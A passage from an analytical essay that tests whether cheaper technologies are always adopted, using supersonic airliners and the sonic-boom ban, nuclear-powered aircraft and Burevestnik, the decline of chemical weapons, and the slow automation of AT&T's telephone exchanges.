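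This view is stronger than the dates suggest, because manufacturers and airlines could see a ban on sonic booms coming. The FAA and President Nixon were already discussing one by the late 1960s. A smaller market makes each aircraft more expensive because development costs are spread over fewer of them, just as the switching cost in the adoption inequality is higher per task for an employer with fewer tasks. By 1973 Concorde's development had cost about £800 million. That is £3.2 million per aircraft over the 250 its makers once hoped to sell, but £57 million over the 14 in airline service.

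Except on special flights for research and testing, the FAA prohibited speeds above Mach 1, the speed of sound, whether or not anyone on the ground heard a boom. A company that spent a fortune on a quiet supersonic airliner still could not have flown it across America at supersonic speed, so the ban removed most of the reward for solving the noise problem that had prompted it.

But the ban did not affect ocean routes, which suited supersonic airliners best. A flight from London to New York is nearly all over water, where Concorde could fly at full speed, yet governments still had to absorb the cost of developing it and most of the cost of building it. Spreading the development cost over more aircraft would not have changed how much fuel each one burned or how many seats it had.

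Later American work also suggests that the ban was not the main cause. In the 1990s NASA and the largest American aircraft and engine makers studied a 300-seat airliner that would fly at 2.4 times the speed of sound. They assumed from the start that it would go supersonic only over water. NASA ended the programme in 1999. The aircraft could not meet the airport noise limits likely by the time it entered service, and it struggled to compete with ordinary jets on cost per seat-mile.

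American rules did not apply in the Soviet Union, where the state airline, Aeroflot, could fly over land and did not have to make a profit. Aeroflot still gave up its supersonic airliner, the Tupolev Tu-144, and its director of operations later said that the aircraft had become too expensive to run. This is a rougher test because the Tu-144 was a much worse aircraft than Concorde. Early versions could fly only 1,600 miles, and the cabin was so loud that passengers wrote each other notes.

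Cost alone would probably have kept supersonic aircraft from taking over most air travel. The ban may well have prevented smaller developments, such as a modest fleet of supersonic business jets or earlier work on quiet designs. Besides leading to the ban, noise turned voters against the 2707 and made supersonic aircraft more expensive, since quieter engines are heavier.

### The proposal to lift the ban

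On 30 June 2026 the American government announced a plan to replace the speed limit with a noise limit. Operators could fly faster than sound over land if the pressure jump at the ground stayed at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot. Aerospace America points out that this limit applies to pressure and sets no standard for loudness or annoyance. The FAA says that at about that level the boom is reduced to a low rumble comparable to background street noise.

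The FAA took comments on the proposal until 17 August, according to Knobbe Martens' *Supersonic Flight Could Return to the U.S. Soon* (2026). It also planned to propose noise limits for take-off and landing later in 2026, and it aims to finish both rules by mid-2027. The 1973 ban stays in force until it does. The Supersonic Aviation Modernization Act, which would make the same change, had passed the House by early June, according to Tech Times' *NASA X-59 Supersonic Flight Imminent as Congress Moves to Lift 53-Year Ban* (2026). It was still before Congress in August, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*.

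The FAA expects operators to meet the limit at first with a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground than in the cold air at cruising height, so a shock wave bends upward as it descends. If the aircraft is only slightly supersonic, the wave turns back up before it reaches the ground.

The same physics limits how fast the aircraft can go. In still air at standard temperatures, sound travels at about 340 metres a second at sea level and 295 at cruising height. The boom stays off the ground as long as the aircraft moves more slowly than sound does at ground level, so the highest quiet speed is

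340 / 295 ≈ Mach 1.15

or about 760 miles an hour. Wind, temperature and high ground change the exact figure. On a flight of 2,500 miles, an aircraft at that speed would save roughly an hour compared with an ordinary airliner cruising at 575 miles an hour. At Mach 1.7 it would save about two hours. The new rule would therefore open routes across America to supersonic aircraft, but passengers would get only about half the benefit.

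The FAA cannot say what Mach cutoff will cost because it has no data on the price of the avionics and flight planning required. The savings it can calculate, about $2.4 million over five years, come from reduced paperwork. It knows of only two manufacturers actively developing supersonic passenger aircraft.

One of them is Boom Supersonic, an American company planning an airliner, Overture, that would cruise at Mach 1.7. Its small test aircraft, the XB-1, broke the sound barrier in January 2025 and demonstrated Mach cutoff the following month. None of the three big engine makers would build an engine for Overture, so Boom is developing its own. It first ran the engine's core on 21 November 2026, according to *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time* (Ryan, 2026). The complete engine still needs development and certification.

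Boom plans to sell the same core first in a 42-megawatt turbine that generates electricity for AI data centres, with deliveries from mid-2027. Turbine sales could help fund Overture and spread the cost of the engine over many more units. They could also draw the company away from aircraft, and Slashdot's *Supersonic Airliner In Doubt As Company Shifts to Powering AI Data Centers* (2026) describes growing doubts about the airliner. Boom aims to launch Overture in 2029, but Scott Kirby, who runs United Airlines, one of its first customers, said in October that it would take longer, according to EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026).

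NASA is trying to make the boom itself quieter. Its experimental X-59 has a very long, thin nose and a shape that keeps the shock waves from merging, so people below should hear a much softer sound than a normal boom. The aircraft first flew faster than sound on 5 June 2026 (NASA, *Supersonic!*, 2026) and reached its target speed and altitude a week later (Cameron, *NASA’s experimental quiet supersonic plane passes another critical milestone*, 2026). The proposed rule would not allow routine flights if even this softer boom exceeded 0.11 pounds per square foot, because the FAA wants more research on whether the design suits commercial aircraft. An international standard for quiet booms is not due before 2031.

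The next ten or fifteen years should show more clearly how much the ban mattered. If airlines buy large numbers of supersonic aircraft for routes across America, the ban had been blocking aircraft that companies could build profitably by the 2020s. Companies might still not have been able to do so in 1975, because engines, materials and computer-aided design have improved a great deal since then. If Overture sells well mainly on ocean routes, where the ban never applied, the more likely explanation is that supersonic flight became cheaper.

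Weak sales after the rule changes would suggest that cost was the obstacle, but wouldn't prove it. A critic of regulation could fairly reply that saving one hour was never much of a selling point. The evidence would be stronger if regulators allowed quiet booms at full speed because of the X-59's flight results and airlines still weren't interested. Boom's failure alone would prove little, because new aircraft companies often fail for reasons unrelated to their product.

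### A reactor in an aeroplane

Uranium seemed an ideal aircraft fuel. Splitting all the atoms in a kilogram of it releases nearly two million times as much heat as burning a kilogram of jet fuel, so a nuclear bomber could stay in the air for days and reach any target without refuelling. The United States began work on one in 1946.

A jet engine compresses air, heats it and lets it rush out of the back. The heat normally comes from burning fuel, but a reactor can provide it instead. In the direct cycle, which General Electric worked on, air from the compressor flows through the hot reactor core and then out through the turbine. This is fairly simple, but the air picks up some radioactivity. In the indirect cycle, which the engine maker Pratt & Whitney worked on, liquid metal carries heat from the reactor to a radiator inside the engine. The exhaust is cleaner because the air never touches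 the core, but the aircraft has to carry pipes, pumps and very hot liquid metal.

Either way, the crew sits a short distance from a running reactor. Shielding weakens radiation by a roughly constant fraction for each layer added. If a thickness d of some material stops half the radiation, the fraction that gets through a thickness x is

2^(−x/d)

Cutting the radiation a thousandfold therefore takes about ten such layers. Engineers can use metres of concrete on land, but in an aircraft every tonne of shielding takes the place of bombs or structure, and the reactor is already heavy.

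Engineers split the shielding between the reactor and the crew, and placed the reactor and crew as far apart as they could. In the 1950s the Air Force tested this arrangement by flying a converted B-36 bomber carrying a small working reactor, which did not drive the engines. The crew's shielded compartment alone weighed more than ten tons. A smaller aircraft would have needed a shield almost as thick, so the design made sense only for very large bombers.

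In 1963 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the nuclear aircraft programme. It had lasted 15 years and cost about $1,040 million, including $839 million for operations and $201 million for buildings and equipment. Engineers had run turbojets on nuclear heat on the ground, but they had never built a prototype aeroplane or flown one on nuclear power.

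The GAO blamed much of the trouble on changing goals. The programme moved between long-term research and a rush to build a weapon, and the Air Force cancelled a planned weapon system in 1956. The government spent about $17 million on major facilities that engineers hardly used or never used for their intended purpose. At one point the Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for the reactor, waited more than two years for a decision from the Department of Defense. The Commission warned that it might develop a reactor capable of sustained flight only to find that the military had no use for it.

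President Kennedy cancelled the nuclear-powered aircraft programme in March 1961. He told Congress that after nearly 15 years and about $1 billion, a militarily useful aircraft was still a very remote prospect. General Electric, however, could point out that its engines had run on a reactor's heat and that its customer had kept changing the assignment. The main contractors broadly agreed with the GAO's facts when it asked them for comments.

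Both accounts can be true. An engine that runs on a test stand may still be far from powering a useful bomber, and steadier management might have brought it closer. But whether a bomber would be "useful," in Kennedy's word, also depended on what else the military could buy, and by 1961 it had many alternatives.

The Air Force wanted a weapon that could reach the Soviet Union from America and that a surprise attack could not destroy on the ground. Conventional bombers could already fly that far by refueling in the air. Long-range missiles, which entered American service in 1959, could reach their targets in about half an hour with no crew. In late 1960 the Navy began patrols with missile-carrying submarines, which could hide for weeks. The nuclear-powered bomber would have been slower than a missile and easier to find than a submarine, and the government would still have had to pay to finish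 developing it.

Reactors did have an overwhelming advantage in submarines. A diesel submarine has to come up, or nearly up, to get air for its engines, while a reactor needs none. The first nuclear submarine, the Nautilus, went to sea in 1955, and the US Navy commissioned its last diesel attack submarine only four years later. Nuclear power never came into use in aircraft, mainly because shielding is a much greater burden there than in a ship that weighs thousands of tons and floats.

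### Does it help to leave out the crew?

If shielding the crew was the main problem, an aircraft without a crew might solve it. Russia has built Burevestnik, a cruise missile powered by a nuclear reactor. A cruise missile is in effect a small pilotless aircraft that carries a warhead. The head of Russia's general staff reported that Burevestnik flew 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours under nuclear power on 21 October 2025.

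Without a crew, the missile needs only enough shielding to protect its electronics, so it can be far smaller than a bomber. It makes a single flight, so it does not have to land safely or last for years. A person on board can add costs far beyond wages, and here those costs had helped make the crewed bomber impractical.

The United States had already tried to build a pilotless nuclear-powered missile under Project Pluto, which began in 1957. Removing the crew solved the weight problem, and in 1964 engineers ran the reactor at full power on the ground for about five minutes. The Pentagon cancelled the project within weeks because ballistic missiles could do the job sooner and with less danger, and nobody had found a safe place to test a missile that left radioactive exhaust behind it.

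Burevestnik competes with the same alternatives. The Russian figures imply an average speed of about 930 kilometres an hour, roughly that of an airliner, while a ballistic missile can reach another continent in about half an hour. Russia says Burevestnik can fly around defences and approach from any direction. Western arms-control specialists doubt that this adds much, because Russia already has enough ballistic missiles to overwhelm American defences, and fighters could shoot down a slow missile if they found it. They also worry about accidents. American officials linked a 2019 explosion in northern Russia, which killed at least five people, to work on the missile.

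The distance and flight time come from the Russian military, and a successful test does not mean the missile is in service. After the October flight, President Putin said that Russia still had to decide how to classify and use the missile, and told the armed forces to start preparing bases. In 2024, the analyst Decker Eveleth had used satellite images to identify what appears to be a launch site beside a nuclear warhead store near Vologda. Russia clearly thinks the missile is worth pursuing, perhaps because it is useful, or perhaps because Russia's leaders value the prestige and bargaining power.

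Supersonic airliners failed first on cost. Concorde was cheaper only for passengers who valued their time very highly, and there were too few of them to pay for the aircraft. People on the ground also found the noise unacceptable, and the prohibition came last. The nuclear bomber failed on cost too, because missiles and submarines met the same need before anyone had a working aircraft to compare with them. Burevestnik has no crew to shield, but nobody has shown that it does anything more cheaply than the missiles Russia already has. None of the three is a strict counterexample to the claim that a cost advantage makes adoption inevitable, because none was shown to have an advantage once all costs were counted.

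## Chemical weapons: why most armies stopped using them

Unlike the supersonic airliner and the nuclear-powered bomber, poison gas was adopted. Both sides used it on a huge scale in the First World War, and then most armies gave it up. People often call gas a cheap weapon, so its decline looks like a case in which armies abandoned the cheaper option.

Gas is a counterexample to the inevitability claim only if it was legal and good value and armies still stopped using it. The claim has an exception for bans, so a ban would explain the decline without weakening the claim. If gas gave poor results for the money, it never had the advantage that the claim requires.

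### A century of gas warfare

At the Hague Conference of 1899, governments agreed to the first ban on using shells that spread asphyxiating gas, before anyone had developed such shells. Price and Tannenwald write in *Norms and Deterrence* that delegates accepted the ban largely because they thought it had little significance. Germany attacked with chlorine near Ypres, in Belgium, in April 1915, and Britain and France soon used gas too.

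Alternate Timelines, a history website, gives the commonly quoted totals for the war of about 1.3 million gas casualties and around 90,000 deaths among them, a death rate of roughly 7 percent. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, reports that wounds from conventional weapons were 10 to 12 times more likely to be fatal than gas injuries. The two figures cannot describe the same soldiers, because at least 70 percent of men wounded by conventional weapons would then have died, and the actual share was far lower. The ratio probably comes from armies with good masks, while the total includes Russian troops, who had few.

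After the war, the chemical industry and the gas warfare lobby in Britain and America exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and funding. This backfired when the fear they spread led to new efforts to ban gas. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete prohibition, although a subcommittee of experts had unanimously recommended treating gas like any other weapon. That treaty never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925. The Protocol forbids using gas in war but not making or storing it, and many governments reserved the right to use it against anyone who used it first.

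Italy nevertheless used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used it in China from 1937. No reliable count of the victims exists for either war. In Europe, none of the main powers used gas systematically on the battlefield between 1939 and 1945. (Germany murdered enormous numbers of Jews and other prisoners with gas in its death camps, so its leaders had no objection to gas as such.)

The heaviest use of chemical weapons since 1918 was in Iraq's war with Iran from 1980 to 1988. Gas killed or injured tens of thousands of Iranians, and an Iraqi chemical attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in March 1988 killed as many as 5,000 people.

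The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, goes much further than the Geneva Protocol. It bans members from developing, making or keeping chemical weapons, and it has its own inspectors, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). On 7 July 2023 the United States destroyed the last weapon in members' declared stockpiles. By then inspectors had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes, according to the OPCW (2023). The convention had 193 members. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* lists four countries outside it: Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan.

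A country's declaration can leave out many weapons, as Syria's did. In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons program recovered* (The New Arab) reports that Syria joined the convention soon afterwards and declared 1,300 tons of chemical weapons, but that its forces kept using them. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) mentions a sarin attack in 2017 and a chlorine attack in 2018. Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. In May 2026 inspectors reported finding dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, according to the Associated Press (2026). Syria had declared 26 sites, and the OPCW suspects there are about 100 more.

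The newest evidence comes from Ukraine. *Over 13,300 cases of russia's use of chemical agents on the battlefield*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes Russian use as mostly episodic in 2023 and much more intense from 2024. By November 2026 Ukraine's count had passed 14,000, according to the news agency UNN (2026). The laboratory evidence is for riot control agents such as CS, a tear gas that police may use but the convention forbids as a method of warfare. Samples from three OPCW visits contained such agents, according to a statement by Ukraine (2026). *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*, in Arms Control Today, explains that the inspectors had no mandate to find out who had used them. In *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski* (2026), Germany's delegate also accuses Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent.

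Ukraine has since investigated a 2024 tear-gas attack and blamed Russian troops. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the OPCW found Ukraine's handling of the evidence met its standards. That makes the evidence harder to dismiss, although the investigators belong to one side in the war. Russia's envoy replied that the report relies on a fabricated social media post. He also accuses Ukraine of using toxic agents against Russians, according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti (2026).

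The table adds two facts about each case that help to explain who used gas and against whom.

| Conflict | User and target | Could the target reply in kind? | Main rule at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First World War, 1915–18 | Both sides, against each other | Yes | Hague ban on gas shells |
| Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Italy, against Ethiopians | No | Geneva Protocol; both countries had joined |
| China, from 1937 | Japan, against Chinese forces | Hardly | Geneva Protocol; Japan had signed but not ratified |
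| Europe, 1939–45 | No systematic battlefield use | Yes | Geneva Protocol |
| Iran–Iraq war, 1980–88 | Iraq, against Iranians and Kurds | Hardly | Geneva Protocol; both countries had joined |
| Syria, 2013–18 | Assad's forces, mostly against civilians | No | Geneva Protocol, then also the 1997 convention |
| Ukraine, since 2022 | Russia, by Ukraine's account, against troops | No known stockpile | 1997 convention |

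### A taboo on gas

Germany defended its use of gas in the First World War by arguing that shells and guns were no less cruel. When the US Senate considered the Geneva Protocol, Senator David Reed argued openly that it was kinder to blind an enemy for an hour than to stab him with a bayonet. Price and Tannenwald point out that such arguments later became unacceptable. Iraq admitted using gas only in the last year of its war with Iran, and even then it claimed to support the general rule against such weapons.

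Richard Price, a political scientist who wrote a book on chemical weapons, argues that armies stopped using gas partly because governments came to see it as something civilised states do not use. As a result, it never became an ordinary weapon. If he is right, governments should find the taboo easiest to break against people they regard as uncivilised. Italy did justify its gas attacks on Ethiopia by claiming that the country did not deserve to rank as a civilised nation. In 1988 Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, defended his country's use of gas by telling his critics, "You are living on a civilized continent."

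The war in the Pacific fits this pattern less well. American troops burned Japanese soldiers out of caves with flamethrowers but did not use gas. Price and Tannenwald treat this as evidence for the taboo, because they think gas would have worked extremely well there and Japan posed no threat of retaliation. But many Americans openly despised the Japanese, so if contempt for an enemy weakens the taboo, the taboo should have been weak in the Pacific.

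*Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (2024) analyses a 1944 survey of American enlisted men in Hawaii. In the survey, 24 percent favoured using chemical weapons first against Japan and 67 percent favoured using them only in retaliation, so few rejected them altogether. Men who had experienced tear gas in training were less willing to use chemical weapons.

Two months after the Ghouta attack, Price (2013) argued that the attack was reinforcing the taboo, since both sides in Syria denied using gas and most of the world condemned it. Assad's forces kept using gas for years afterward. Denials show that a government expects consequences if caught, but not that it will refrain from using gas. If obeying the taboo and breaking it both count as signs of its strength, it is hard to say what would count as a sign of weakness.

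### Armies that disliked gas

Between the wars, governments condemned gas, submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of non-military targets. Only the restraint on gas lasted through the Second World War in Europe, so condemnation alone cannot explain why it held. *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994) attributes the difference to military culture, meaning an armed service's beliefs about the best way to fight.

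Neither the British nor the German army wanted gas, whereas Germany's navy regarded attacks on trade as a central part of war and Britain's air force had built itself around bombing. British army officers disliked the civilian chemists who came with gas, and their army, which Legro compares to a collection of social clubs, looked down on technical specialists. The British air force did not want to carry gas in place of explosive and incendiary bombs. German commanders planned fast advances, and gas would have slowed them down and jammed their supply lines.

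Legro's best evidence is how the two countries reacted to accidents. After German bombers hit London by mistake in August 1940, Britain bombed Berlin. But when Polish troops defending a bridge against the German invasion in 1939 used mustard gas, the German army assumed, on little evidence, that the Polish high command had not ordered it. General Halder stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In December 1943 a German bomb hit, in the Italian port of Bari, an American ship carrying mustard gas. By Legro's account the raid killed some 1,000 civilians, as well as soldiers, many of them through contaminated water and air. The Allies tried to cover up the accident and did not use it as an excuse to start a gas war.

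This explanation concerns the attacker, so it is little help in predicting who the victims will be. It predicts that an army that dislikes gas will hold back even when an enemy provokes it. Applying it to Italy or Iraq would require evidence from earlier plans and training that their officers favoured gas, because inferring that preference from their use of gas would be circular.

The officers also had a practical reason to dislike gas, because it would have hindered a German advance. But Legro thinks culture made armies undervalue gas. In a 1939 review, the British expected chemical troops to play a larger part than in the previous war. In 1944 Britain's military chiefs still preferred conventional bombs to gas, although the bombing campaign was not working as they had intended.

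### Fear of retaliation

At the start of the Second World War, Britain and Germany promised each other not to use gas first, and both prepared to retaliate with gas if attacked with it. According to *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* (Legro, 2000), fear of Allied retaliation significantly influenced at least the German armed forces. Germany also lacked raw materials, had few of its latest agents ready to use and was winning without them. Britain was cautious about Japan for a similar reason. By 1942 it had strong evidence that Japan was using gas in China, but the army preferred to ignore this because a British response might have led to gas attacks on India.

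If fear of retaliation stops armies from using gas, its victims should be people who cannot reply in kind. Every case in the table after 1918 fits, so this explanation predicts who gets attacked better than the other three. It explains less well why armies sometimes didn't use gas at all. Price and Tannenwald list the Spanish Civil War, the Korean War and the French war in Indochina as wars in which nobody used gas even though there was no threat of retaliation in kind. By 1944 India was no longer at risk, yet Britain's military chiefs still refused to accept the evidence that Japan had used gas.

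Price and Tannenwald also ask why leaders feared gas more than firebombing, which they were willing to risk. They think only the taboo can explain this greater fear. Leaders may instead have expected gas to burden both armies without giving either a lasting advantage. Bombing seemed to offer a way to win, so they accepted the retaliation it would bring.

### Poor results for the money

The military historian Bret Devereaux argues in *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (2020), an essay on his blog ACOUP, that strong armies gave up gas because high explosives work better. Protection against gas is cheap. He prices a modern mask and suit at about $470 together, compared with around $700 for a rifle. But no armour a soldier can carry will stop a large bomb.

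Suppose a gas attack costs the same as an attack with explosives and disables three times as many unprotected soldiers, but has no effect on soldiers with protection. If more than two-thirds of the enemy have protection, explosives will disable more soldiers for the same money. Gas can therefore be good value against a poor army but a waste of money against one rich enough to protect most of its soldiers.

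Gas also doesn't suit the way the strongest armies now fight. Devereaux, drawing on the political scientist Stephen Biddle, explains that these armies survive by hiding and win by moving faster than the enemy can respond. Gas can contaminate the ground they need to cross. Hiding and moving fast require expensive equipment, long training and junior officers who can act without orders, and many dictators don't trust their officers enough to allow that. Armies that can't fight this way fall back on trenches and sieges, where gas may still be useful. Iraq turned to gas after its attempt at a fast-moving war against Iran failed. Assad had few modern bombs, so his alternatives to gas in Syria included barrels full of explosives and scrap metal.

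The Second World War supports Devereaux's argument. If competition forces countries to adopt useful technologies, as Dafoe argues, the pressure should be greatest when they are fighting to survive. In 1915, within months of one army using gas, its enemies were using it too. But in 1941, even with German troops near Moscow, Stalin did not use gas on a large scale. Devereaux doubts that either morality or fear of escalation would have stopped him from using a weapon he thought could win the war.

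The great powers' choice of treaties supports the same conclusion. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the treaty banning landmines, but all three joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Devereaux concludes that governments ban weapons only once the great powers have no use for them. Price and Tannenwald disagree, noting that militaries have often judged gas useful. The United States and Russia together declared about 70,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, which suggests they saw some use for them, although armies do keep old weapons.

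If Devereaux is right, we would expect weak armies to use gas mainly against other weak armies and unprotected civilians. Italy does not fit easily, since it had aircraft and tanks and was far stronger than Ethiopia. Cross (2017), in *Long Ignored*, challenges the common view that chemical weapons have no place in modern conflicts, pointing to their use against insurgents. Insurgents rarely have good protection against gas, so even a strong army might find it worthwhile.

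Russia has plenty of explosives, yet Ukraine reports that Russian forces use chemical munitions to drive soldiers out of shelters. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) gives Ukrainian figures of over 2,100 servicemen treated and three deaths. The gas kills very few people, but a soldier who leaves a shelter faces bullets and explosives. Gas can therefore be a poor substitute for explosives and still make them more effective. Devereaux leaves non-lethal agents out of his argument, so it does not cover most of this use.

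### What the bans achieved

The Hague ban was already in place when the First World War began, but it did not prevent gas warfare. Strong armies largely stopped using gas against each other in 1918, before the Geneva Protocol of 1925 and the ban with inspections that took effect in 1997. Effective prohibition therefore came after this decline and cannot have caused it.

The earlier, weaker rules may have helped discourage the use of gas. Price and Tannenwald argue that legal and moral objections kept armies from making gas a standard weapon, so they were not properly prepared to use it when the Second World War began. An expected ban on sonic booms may have discouraged makers of supersonic airliners in a similar way. The 1997 convention has made a return to gas harder, because countries that destroyed their stockpiles and factories would have to rebuild them before using gas on a large scale.

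Bans worked worst when the targets had no protection, which is also when gas was most useful. Italy and Iraq both broke the Geneva Protocol, and Syria used gas before and after it joined the convention. The penalties have been modest. The United States launched airstrikes after the Syrian attacks of 2017 and 2018. UNN reported that in November 2026 Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the OPCW's executive council. A government that fears losing a war may well accept such penalties.

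Government Executive's *Why America Cares About Chemical Weapons* (2017) argues that the rule against chemical weapons helps the United States win wars by keeping them conventional. On that view, enforcing the ban most benefits countries with little need for gas.

Gas got its reputation for cheapness partly from a comparison with nuclear weapons, as "the poor man's atomic bomb". Compared with explosives, it seems to have cost more for each military result against troops with good protection. Britain's official history of the First World War concluded that gas "made war uncomfortable … to no purpose". Retaliation and the loss of allies also belong in its full cost, just as liability belongs in an employer's. (A defender of the inevitability claim who counted every moral objection as a cost, however, would make the claim true by definition.)

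The Pacific war comes closest to a strict counterexample. The United States had gas and did not ratify the Geneva Protocol until 1975, so the treaty did not bind it. If Price and Tannenwald are right, gas would have been enormously effective against Japanese troops in caves and tunnels, with no threat of retaliation. But nobody tested that judgement in battle, and the war ended before anyone could learn how long the United States would have held back.

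## Automation that was cheaper and legal but spread slowly

Automatic telephone exchanges, tractors and automatic lifts are a more direct test of the claim that cheaper machines always replace people than poison gas or supersonic airliners, because they took over paid work and no law forbade them. All three took decades to spread. The longer they were cheaper than workers during that time, the more their slow spread counts against the claim.

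### Ninety years to replace the switchboard

Each early telephone was wired to a local exchange, where an operator asked whom the caller wanted and joined the two lines by plugging a cord into a switchboard. In a large city, one operator usually took the request and passed it to a second, who rang the other telephone. At busy times the first operator might handle 200 to 300 calls an hour.

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a machine to connect telephone calls in 1889, supposedly because the local operator was married to a competitor and was diverting his calls. In the system that grew out of his invention, callers turned a dial, and each turn sent electrical pulses down the line. The pulses moved switches at the exchange until they completed the circuit. The system could connect local calls without an operator.

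Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, used company archives to study why AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, took so long to adopt automatic switching. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it was not significantly cheaper than using operators and gave no better service. In 1917 its engineers recommended the machines, but only for large cities with several exchanges, where they expected to need 70 to 80 percent fewer operators. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dial service covered 32 percent of its telephones by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. The last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island off California, closed in June 1978.

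The 89 years from Strowger's invention to the Catalina exchange greatly overstate the diffusion lag, because for nearly thirty of them AT&T had no evidence that the machine was cheaper. Counting from 1917, and assuming a steady rise between 1930 and 1940, dial took about 19 years to reach half of AT&T's telephones. The same two shares give a growth rate for the logistic curve:

b = ln[(0.60/0.40) / (0.32/0.68)] / 10 ≈ 0.12 a year

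At that rate, going from 10 to 90 percent takes about 38 years, close to the 41-year average that Grubler found across 265 changes. This is a rough estimate from a decade that included the Great Depression, when AT&T planned few conversions. Wartime copper shortages then stopped almost all new installations.

### Why big cities came first

Even 1917 is too early a starting date for most of the country. An exchange area with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so 45,000 subscribers can make more than a billion different ones. As a city grew, operators had to reach more switchboard positions, learn more exchange names and pass calls through more hands. Feigenbaum and Gross therefore treat the cost of manual service as roughly proportional to the square of the number of subscribers. If a machine saves d per possible connection and converting the area costs F, the machine pays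 when

dQ²/2 > F, or Q > √(2F/d)

In this model, a city with ten times as many subscribers saves a hundred times as much. If the machine just pays for itself in one town, engineers must quadruple the saving per connection or cut the cost of conversion by three-quarters before it does so in a town half the size. Rapid progress in the laboratory can therefore take decades to reach small towns, and in 1940 about 43.5 percent of Americans still lived in rural areas.

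The square law probably exaggerates the difference, because converting a large city costs more than converting a small one and most subscribers never call most of the others. Across the industry, manual service also needed less labour per call as it grew. Between 1902 and 1917, before AT&T had any dial telephones, the number of calls more than quadrupled while employees per million calls fell from 15.5 to 12.0. That average covers all towns and all types of employee, so operators in the biggest cities may still have been struggling.

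The order in which cities converted is stronger evidence. AT&T's regional companies made their own decisions and nobody kept a complete list, so Feigenbaum and Gross searched more than 26,000 newspaper pages for reports of conversions. By combining these reports with an AT&T list of large cities, they identified 688 cities that had converted at least partly by April 1940.

| City's rank by population in 1910 | Share at least partly converted by 1940 |
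|---|---|
| 1–50 | 98% |
| 51–100 | 79% |
| 101–500 | 31% |
| All others in the sample | 7% |

A city's population explained far more of the timing of its conversion than any other factor measured. Cities where more young women already had jobs, which presumably made operators harder to hire, did not convert sooner.

Some delays had little to do with size. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched to dial telephone service in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, didn't switch until March 1939. If dial service saved money in Lawrence, it probably would have done so in Lowell long before 1939, which makes the 14-year delay one of the clearest examples of a firm passing up a saving. But nobody has published the costs for the two towns, and Lowell's managers may have had a good reason to wait.

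### Changing everything around the switchboard

City size cannot explain why the largest cities also relied on operators for so long. They did so partly because the early machines were not good enough, and partly because AT&T had built its whole business around operators, who also timed calls, wrote billing tickets, helped callers who were lost and dealt with emergencies.

Removing operators meant finding other ways to do their work. Customers needed new telephones, new numbers, new directories and lessons in dialling, and some resented doing the operator's work themselves. State regulators had to approve any change in prices. One of the hardest problems was that callers in big cities asked for an exchange by name, followed by four digits, but a dial had only numbers. AT&T printed letters beside the numbers so that callers could dial the start of the exchange's name. Preparing each exchange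 typically took two to three years, and the changeover itself took a few minutes.

Feigenbaum and Gross built a model of this problem. Every activity in the firm, such as billing, combines a task of its own with switching. Done by hand, the pair of tasks has a basic cost of 1. A machine saves α/2 on each task it takes over, and the firm saves a further β if both tasks use the same method, because they then fit together. With the illustrative values α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, the cost of each activity is:

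- 1 − β = 0.80 if people do both tasks
- 1 − α/2 = 0.85 if a machine does only the switching
- 1 − α − β = 0.50 if machines do both

Automating only the switchboard leaves the firm worse off, even though the machine does the switching for less. Automating everything cuts the cost by more than a third, but the firm has to invest in every activity at once. A firm in this position may do nothing for years and then change a lot quickly.

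Economists call this kind of spending complementary investment. It is part of the switching cost K in the adoption inequality, but AT&T could not have switched in 1900 just by paying K, because nobody had yet worked out some of the changes it needed. Feigenbaum and Gross describe the same difficulty at the American tax agency in the 1960s, where computers could not take over processing returns until the agency had set up a new system of taxpayer numbers and moved work between offices. Mechanical washers and dryers, by contrast, could replace hand laundering without much else changing.

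AT&T may have had little reason to cut costs, since it was a monopoly with few rivals and regulators limited its return on capital. Feigenbaum and Gross respond that the rules rewarded investment in equipment, which AT&T could use to justify higher prices. They also point out that Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to replace its manual exchanges, and Australia from 1912 to 1991.

The foreign comparison is weaker than it looks, because state postal services ran the telephones in both countries and had no more competition than AT&T. Better evidence comes from the thousands of independent American companies that entered the business after Bell's patents expired in 1894. Many competed directly with AT&T, and they could buy Strowger's equipment, but only a handful adopted it in the next 25 years. Competition does not seem to have sped up adoption much while the machine's advantage was small. It is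 harder to say whether it would have done so after 1917, since AT&T was buying up its rivals by then.

### What happened to the operators

*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) examined how the switch to dial service affected telephone operators, who were mostly young, white, American-born women. It compared cities before and after the switch with similar-sized cities that still had manual service, concentrating on places with up to 100,000 people, where the whole town usually switched on one day. The number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell immediately by 50 to 80 percent. Operators still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies.

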